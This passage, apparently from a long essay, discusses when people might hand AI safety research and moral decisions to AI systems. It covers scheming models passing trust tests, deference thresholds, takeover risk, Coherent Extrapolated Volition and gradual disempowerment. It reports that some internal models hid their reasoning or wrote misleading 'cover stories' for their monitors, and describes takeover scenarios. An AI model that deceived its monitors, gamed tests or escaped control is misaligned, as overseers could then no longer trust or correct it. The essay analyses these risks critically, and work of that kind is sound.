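A scheming system would try to do well in any test that it thought would decide whether people trusted it. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a system is scheming. A schemer would always pass their tests, while a system that isn't scheming would pass 60% of the time, because some of those lack the necessary judgement. If the system passes, the chance that it is scheming rises to

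0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 29%

So a system that passes can be more likely to be scheming than it seemed before the test, even though the test also rules out honest systems that aren't good enough. Greenblatt therefore wants developers to address scheming by other means before relying on such tests.

Even if an AI system isn't scheming, the tests are difficult to design. Developers could remove part of a well-understood subject, such as string theory, from the training data and see how well the system explores that part on its own. They could compare its work with people's unpublished research. They could also limit how far they have to extrapolate by running a rehearsal a fifth as long as the real task.

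Greenblatt's more unusual suggestion is to train several versions of a system with deliberately worse supervision and see how much worse they behave. If they behave much worse when the human graders have less time or skill, the system has probably learned to satisfy its graders, and its work is likely to be poor where even the best graders can't follow it. If the quality of supervision makes little difference, developers have some reason to expect good work on tasks that nobody can grade.

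None of this would give strong assurance, because the real task includes steps that are too dangerous to rehearse, such as building a more capable AI system. Greenblatt expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, and much easier if they have a few years.

### The indifference point

A company may have to decide whether to defer to AI systems before it has good evidence. Greenblatt calls the point at which the company's best guess is that deferring would be as good as the alternatives the "indifference point". Beyond it, deferring is better, though it may still be extremely risky. He thinks it could make sense, as a last resort if time had almost run out, to defer to systems that are probably scheming.

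An invented example shows how a worse alternative lowers the bar. Suppose that an aligned system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster by mistake, and a misaligned one is certain to cause a disaster. Let *a* be the chance of disaster if the company doesn't defer now. Deferring to an aligned system reduces the risk by *a* − 0.05, and deferring to a misaligned one increases it by 1 − *a*. These are G and L in the formula L / (G + L), so the company should defer if the probability that the system is aligned is above

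(1 − *a*) / 0.95

| Company's situation | Chance of disaster if it doesn't defer now | Confidence in alignment needed to defer |
|---|---|---|
| It has two more years for safety work | 14.5% | 90% |
| A careless rival is close behind | 46% | 57% |
| A disaster is almost certain unless AI prevents it | 95% | 5% |

The company with two more years has a 5% chance of disaster while it works and a 10% chance when it defers, so its total risk of disaster is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%. If the company with a careless rival waits, it has a 60% chance of losing the race, in which case the rival's system has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it stays ahead, it faces the same 10% risk when it defers. Its total risk from waiting is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%.

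A company that is 70% confident in its system should wait if it has two more years but defer to the system if a rival is close behind, even though the system and the evidence about it are the same in both cases. This is a strong objection to the claim that delegating to a system that fails the verification condition is always absurd, because a company can reasonably choose such a system when every option is dangerous.

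But companies partly create the emergency that would justify this choice. If two companies each defer early because they expect the other to do so, each becomes the careless rival that the other is reacting to. Greenblatt says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time would be far better. He thinks a company with limited time should spend most of it preparing the systems or solving earlier safety problems, but leave some for the systems to use after the handover.

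A company deciding whether to hand its safety research to AI is also a poor judge of its alternatives. Greenblatt describes a leader who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no such risk. Everyone else would bear most of the danger without getting the glory. As with Robodebt, the people harmed would not be the ones who chose the system.

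### Trust too early, decisions too late

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes to trust AI systems too early, giving them control of the data centres they run on and permission to improve themselves while they might still be untrustworthy. They also expect these people to hand over decisions too late, insisting on approving ones that the systems could make better and faster. The result could be a period in which AI systems were able to take over the world but were not allowed to solve many of its problems.

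The group compares the choice to a charity's board hiring a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board, push out critics and become impossible to dismiss. Another might be honest and obey every order, but take bigger risks than the board would like or lead the charity in a direction the board never intended. The board could trust the second candidate not to seize control and still have good reason to limit what she decides. The group therefore admits that its awkward period might sometimes make sense, because AI systems could be honest and obedient but have somewhat different long-term goals from people.

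Greenblatt also worries that companies might put off handing over control while they continue to train more powerful models, because the handover sounds more frightening. They would then face the same decision later with more dangerous systems.

Nobody has said exactly when trust has been handed over, which is a difficulty for the group's advice. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, but few people would say that the shareholders had therefore handed over trust. Laws, wages and rival loyalties make such a conspiracy unlikely. A critic suggested asking instead how much oversight there is, what checks and balances exist, and whether power lies with one AI system or with many competing ones.

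The critic also feared that the vagueness would make reckless plans sound inevitable. In a weak sense, any society that relies on AI has handed over trust, because the systems could do great harm if they all acted together. Someone could prove that weak claim, then treat a dangerous early handover as equally unavoidable. The term is still useful for answering a company that says people will make all the important decisions, because the AI systems in its data centres may be able to take over anyway. But a forecast that people will hand over trust by a certain date can't be judged without a clearer threshold.

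Others object to treating reliance on untrustworthy systems as normal. Greenblatt suggested that a handover might be wise despite a serious chance of scheming, because the alternatives could be worse. One reply was that people shouldn't accept something as reasonable merely because it will probably happen. Both sides agree that the alternatives could be worse, but they disagree about what to say in public. This could affect the outcome, because governments and companies will put less effort into making a desperate handover unnecessary if they come to regard it as the ordinary plan.

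### Slowing down instead

Slowing AI development could improve the alternatives, which would raise the standard a system has to meet. In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), by "takeover" he meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

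Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three on the current course. These are one expert's judgements, which nobody can derive from a record of past cases. But in the invented example, even a 10% risk would be a strong reason to spend more time on safety if a company could do so without making things worse.

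Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, a narrower proposal than halting all AI work. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. Better security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve.

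The argument for improving security first is that a company can slow down safely only if nobody can steal its work and race ahead. If its security is poor and its models become dangerous, it may have to choose between continuing and letting a thief overtake it. In the example, better security would raise the confidence the company needs from 57% towards 90%. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee but was speaking as a private citizen, admitted that few people share his view. He thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

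Greenblatt notes that delay also has downsides, since people will die of diseases that AI might have cured and some risk of other disasters continues. He also expects a fixed amount of delay to be more useful once AI systems are capable enough to help with the safety work. A company that paused too early could use up its lead and have no time left when the most dangerous systems arrived. This is a reason to time a pause carefully, but not a reason to put off improving security, which makes every later pause easier.

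Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen anonymous sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described many employees who no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. The article doesn't establish how common each view is.

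The companies and their staff have also debated keeping future models for internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but would not prevent a dangerous handover of safety research, because the agents would do that research inside the company anyway. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

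According to the report, some advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If this is true, developers have not ruled out scheming, and good results in behavioural tests are weak evidence that these models are fit to take over safety research. A company that deferred to them now would have to argue that every alternative was worse, including spending the next six to twelve months on security.

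## Letting AI settle moral questions

Greenblatt would let AI systems run AI safety research but wants people to keep the long-run moral choices, and Moor thought no computer should ever set people's basic values. Other writers would let AI systems make these decisions too, choosing what is worth pursuing as well as how to pursue it, which is the largest delegation anyone has proposed.

### What people would want if they knew more

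The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2004). He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has followed Fred's request without helping him. Fred's volition, as Yudkowsky uses the term, is what he would choose if he knew better. In the proposal, an extremely powerful AI would model people's minds, work out what all of them would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed.

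The AI would do much more than correct factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he will believe it more firmly as he gets older. The AI would conclude that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

The further the AI moves from what people now think, the more easily it can go wrong. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to estimate how hard a person's volition would be to explain to them today, how unpredictable it is, and how far it contradicts itself. If the volition was too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down. When the AI measured agreement, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60%.

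In Yudkowsky's plan, this system's first job would be to find out what kind of system people would want and then, if necessary, replace itself. He did not expect it to run the world permanently. He thought programmers had no right to impose their own morality and would make mistakes if they tried. He expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights for an AI to enforce, he would get at least three wrong.

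### Whose better self?

The proposal assumes a fairly definite answer to what someone would want after enough reflection. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised objections to theories that define a person's good by the advice of her ideal self, and in 2013 crazy88 and a co-author applied them to Yudkowsky's plan. A person's outlook changes, so her fully informed self at 20 may disagree with her fully informed self at 60. She may have to live as a nun and as a soldier to compare the two lives, but living one could spoil her judgement of the other. If she forgot each life before starting the next and then recovered all the memories at once, she might be unable to weigh them fairly, or might go mad. Her ideal self might see her ordinary life as people see life after severe brain damage, and advise her that she would be better off dead.

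The essay's partial answer is to simulate many versions of her, which would vote and bargain like members of a parliament. This avoids having one self live every life, though it may not prevent the last problem. The essay also points out that Yudkowsky only needs a method that works well enough for an AI to produce a decent world, whereas the philosophers need a definition of the good that is right in every case.

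People may also keep disagreeing however long they reflect. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI could help discover, because people's moralities belong to particular cultures. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an AI can't settle conflicts between values by finding a higher rule, because that rule would itself be a value people disagree about.

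Under Yudkowsky's plan, the AI would do little where people's volitions conflict. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. An AI that acted only on such agreement could prevent some disasters, but it would do little to settle moral questions about abortion or the treatment of animals.

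The agreement could also be harmful. Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of people might still be selfish after extrapolation and vote to exclude the other 20%. He refused to rule this out in the design, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. His safeguard was a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolation could override. Without it, an AI would tell a kindly lie if it concluded that wiser people would approve. People can already check accuracy and competence against outside facts, so these are much easier to verify than anyone's volition. But people today would have to choose the standard, which carries the same risk of error that worried Yudkowsky. For example, an AI that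 strictly obeyed American law in the 1850s would have helped to return escaped slaves.

### The case for AI that changes its mind

An AI that permanently enforced today's values would also enforce the mistakes in them. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI, and that these systems should revise their moral views in response to good arguments. Someone who opposes handing over most of these decisions can still agree that any AI making them should be open to moral argument. The pseudonymous author wrote the piece as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation, which published it as a personal guest post.

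The argument for the second claim is that almost every past society did things that now seem appalling, so it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that people are wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and fears that they will neglect conscious computer programs. Unless someone locks values in, they will drift, probably towards whatever spreads most easily, and it would be better for them to change for good reasons.

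This is a persuasive case against fixing anyone's values permanently. It is a weaker case for handing control to AI, because people can also change their minds. Bentham's Bulldog replies that they may do so too slowly, and that they often ignore their own conclusions. For example, many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it.

The essay's argument also depends on the stakes being enormous. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world without such guidance would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise world. On these guesses, ordinary human control would lose over 99% of the possible value. Someone who thinks a world of free and fairly happy people already has most of the value of the best possible world would reject these figures and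 much of the urgency that follows from them.

One moral theory can favor an outcome that another ranks below having no people at all. Suppose one world has 1,000 people with a welfare of 2 each, and another has 100 people with a welfare of 10 each. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, so it ranks the first world higher, by 2,000 to 1,000. A critical-level theory subtracts a set level, say 5, from each person's welfare before adding. It scores the first world at −3,000, the second at 500, and a world with no people at 0.

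If there are no moral facts to settle such disputes, Bentham's Bulldog would have AI systems act as if a parliament of moral theories were voting. In one example, totalists have 50% of the seats, people who see no moral reason to create extra happy lives have roughly 30%, and critical-level theorists have 20%. Each group's influence depends on the voting rule. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, the totalists can pass it with the support of either other group, but those two groups cannot pass anything without the totalists. The group with 30% therefore has no more voting power than the group with 20%. If the groups instead divided resources in proportion to their seats, the group with 30% would get one and a half times as much as the group with 20%. Someone has to make the further moral choice between these rules.

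Anthropic has given its model Claude an aim of this kind. In a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, the company says it hopes Claude will follow the true universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it hopes Claude will follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into. If there is no such consensus either, Claude should follow the ideals in Anthropic's document, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

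### Should people keep a veto?

Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a complete beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works if the beginner and Carlsen make the same kind of mistake and the beginner makes more of them. A poor judge's veto can still be useful if it occasionally prevents a disaster.

Suppose 99 of an AI's 100 proposals would each do 1 unit of good, and the other would do 80 units of harm. If people can't veto any of them, the net good is 19 units. If people can, and they wrongly block 30% of the good proposals but have an even chance of stopping the bad one, the expected net good rises to about 29. If the bad proposal is so persuasive that they never stop it, the net falls to about −11.

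The better argument against a veto is that people would use it to block the reforms that mattered most. Slave owners with a veto would have blocked abolition while approving less important changes, such as new roads. If people block 30% of good proposals and those proposals account for half of all the good, the total with a veto drops to 9.5, even if people still have a 50% chance of stopping the disaster. To know whether the veto helps, people would need to know which of their objections were prejudices.

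### Testing a moral reasoner

Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AI systems aren't scheming, are intelligent enough, have stable preferences, don't want to lock in their values, are good at philosophy, and have made good decisions when less was at stake. These are versions of the capability and verification conditions. Some can be tested, but there is no agreed way to measure skill at moral philosophy, which matters most here.

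We can judge Carlsen's skill by his results because the rules of chess determine who won. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing AI systems by having them run a company. That would produce results too, but a good profit wouldn't show that the company treated people well. Another suggestion is to ask professional philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. The philosophers could judge arguments without knowing who wrote them, much as experts judged MYCIN's prescriptions. But if a system understood philosophy better than they did, they might rate its best ideas poorly.

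Developers could build a limited track record for a model's moral judgment by training it only on texts written before, say, 1750 and seeing whether it came to condemn slavery. If it did, it would have anticipated a change that people now endorse. But some people had already condemned slavery by then, so the model might just be repeating them. People would also be judging its answers by today's moral views, so the test could not show whether the model was right about something people still get wrong.

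A Last Judge would have the same difficulty. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 would be horrified, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Horror at an AI's plans is therefore weak evidence that the plans are wrong. But if people disregard their horror entirely, they lose one of their few ways of noticing that an AI's values are monstrous.

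Testers can learn more by looking for bad reasoning in an AI system than by marking its conclusions right or wrong. They could reorder the arguments or change who benefits, and see whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't. Mythos 5 would have done badly on a test like this, since its poor arguments all favoured finishing its task. Failing would be a good reason to reject a system, but passing wouldn't be enough to justify accepting it, because a system can reason consistently and impartially from terrible values.

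Once people had good evidence of an AI's philosophical skill, Bentham's Bulldog would ask it whether its conclusions were objectively true. Trusting its answer would then depend on that evidence. *The Specification Trap* argues that even if moral realism is true, and there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, it provides no method for getting from data about human behaviour to the correct values.

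On some questions, such as whether programs are conscious, there is no disinterested party to ask. Bentham's Bulldog writes that giving digital minds political rights is one way to hand over control, since there could be so many that they would make nearly all the decisions. If 8 billion people voted alongside 8 trillion programs, people would have about 0.1% of the votes. People have an interest in denying that the programs are conscious, and the programs might have an interest in insisting that they are. A company that could copy its own program a billion times would also have an interest in the answer.

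### The gift and the crossword

*Computers in control* (Kuflik, 1999) discusses two complaints about giving computers more control over people's lives. The first is that people are finite and fallible, which limits how reliable they can make their devices. People can still build machines that outperform them. A calculator is better at arithmetic than its designers, and a proof checker catches errors that mathematicians miss. But the calculator's designers could tell when it was wrong. The complaint is much stronger in ethics, where designers may build their own mistaken views into a system and then approve its results because they hold those views.

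Kuflik adds that people make this worse if they depend on computers so much that they lose touch with the experience and insight behind the programs. Yudkowsky similarly worried that if people came to settle every moral question by asking an AI what they would think, they would have no other method of answering that the AI could extrapolate. He therefore wanted the system to help people without arguing with them or explaining its reasoning.

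The second complaint is that some tasks are wrong to hand over to a computer even if it is more reliable than the person. Kuflik's examples are choosing a present for a friend and solving the daily crossword. The complaint seems right but trivial for the crossword. The solver wants the pleasure of working out the answers, so having a computer fill in the grid would remove the only reason to do it.

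Choosing a gift for a friend is a less clear case, because the gift should both please her and show that the giver thought about her. There is nothing wrong with asking the friend's sister for ideas, and asking a program seems no worse. But if the program remembers the birthday, picks the present and sends it, the friend might reasonably feel that the giver had no part in it, even if she loves the present.

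Some moral questions resemble these examples more than others. Deciding whether to forgive a brother is rather like choosing the gift, since he wants forgiveness from his sister and not from an AI system. But when a charity divides its money between two diseases, the patients need the money to go where it does the most good, and it would be self-indulgent for the donors to insist on a worse answer because they had worked it out themselves.

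A community might still value governing itself, since on Kuflik's view it can matter how outcomes come about and who brings them about. But this is a weaker reason to leave decisions to the community when most of those affected have no say. It supports a town's right to make mistakes about its own parks more than a right to make mistakes about animals or future generations. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. That would protect much of what people care about day to day, though it assumes that the AI systems would keep to it.

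### Losing influence a little at a time

People might lose control of their values without deciding to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that gradual improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. As AI replaces workers, governments depend less on their citizens' labour and have less reason to listen to them. AI systems also produce more of what people read and watch, which could make it harder for people to notice or resist their loss of influence.

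Delegating to AI can be sensible for each company that does it, yet leave all of them worse off. Suppose each of 1,000 companies gains 1 by letting AI run it without human managers, but each such change makes every company lose 0.003 because people have less influence over the economy. A company that makes the change is better off by 0.997. Once all 1,000 have made it, each has gained 1 and lost 3, a net loss of 2. A principal who checked only whether her own delegation met the two conditions would miss this, because most of the harm from each decision falls on others.

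*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own the companies and the AI systems, could tax any income the systems earned, and would decide as consumers which culture to pay for. It argues that if AI systems were aligned, the likelier danger would be a few owners and officials gaining power over everyone else. Its guess is that all humans losing power despite good alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned systems could be good for people, and that they would have time to respond to a problem that develops slowly.

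The reply about ownership is weaker than it looks, because owning something doesn't guarantee control of it. Britain's tax agency still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. People's tastes also depend on the culture around them, so consumers may come to want whatever AI systems produce. But British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so the loss was obvious at the time.

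Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives more weight to this kind of conflict. He objects that the theory counts only feedback that worsens the problem and leaves out resistance. People's expectations of AI can change what happens, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can start the withdrawals that ruin it. Fear of losing control could therefore lead people to organise against AI long before they lose it.

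People have already resisted some delegations. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways within days of the last incidents, and one welfare recipient's court case ended Robodebt, though only after four years. In both cases someone could identify a particular decision and who had made it. If many small delegations together leave people with less influence, there may be nobody to sue and no single decision to reverse. Gradual change gives people time to respond, as the critics say, but only if someone is tracking the combined effect.

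### Handing over with a way back

Kuflik concludes that people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, human or computer, as long as they keep "background-oversight" responsibility, which means reviewing from time to time whether the expert is doing what they authorised and being prepared to withdraw the authority. This is much less demanding than approving every decision, so people can still delegate a great deal.

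An invented example shows how much a way back can be worth. Suppose a society is 70% confident that an AI has better moral judgement than its own. If it does, the society gains 1 a year from handing over, and if it doesn't, the society loses 2 a year. Over a century, a permanent handover is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10. If people would notice a mistake and take back control after ten years, the expected loss shrinks to 0.3 × 20 and the handover is worth 64. If they would manage this only with probability q, and never reversed a good handover by mistake, it is worth

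10 + 54q

So a legal right to take back control is useless if people can't recognise the mistake or can't act on it. Each of the earlier difficulties lowers q. People may have no way to test for bad moral judgement, may have lost the habit of making such decisions, or may have adopted the AI's values from the culture it produces.

Yudkowsky understood the danger of irreversible steps, so he preferred to begin with a collective process, which could later give individuals control over their own lives. A system that started by giving each person separate control could never change the rules between them. He also thought programmers should not steer the system but should be able to switch it off until they let it run permanently. After that, it would stop only if it concluded that people didn't want it, and a system that had misread what people wanted could get that wrong too.

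Bentham's Bulldog would make an early handover reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, but doubts that keeping humans in charge is obviously safer. People have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and power can pass from humans to AI systems or back. However, people who wait can still hand over control later, while reversing a handover depends on the AI systems returning it. Waiting is therefore better unless people are about to do something irreversible themselves or face a danger they can't manage without handing over control.

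*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds a formal argument for waiting. Free information never lowers a rational person's expected payoff, and the paper extends this familiar result to values. It recommends treating one's current values as provisional and consulting a range of values before accepting trade-offs between them. The result assumes that reflection takes negligible time and effort, which would not hold for a society facing an urgent threat.

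A government that wanted to keep q high could let an AI set priorities in an area such as health spending for five years, after which its authority would lapse unless people renewed it. A panel of people could keep deciding some of the cases without AI help, so that they still knew how to do it. Giving the vote to trillions of digital minds would be much harder to undo. If the digital minds turned out to be conscious, it would be wrong to delete them or take their votes away. If people were still unsure whether they were conscious, the digital minds would outvote anyone who proposed doing either.
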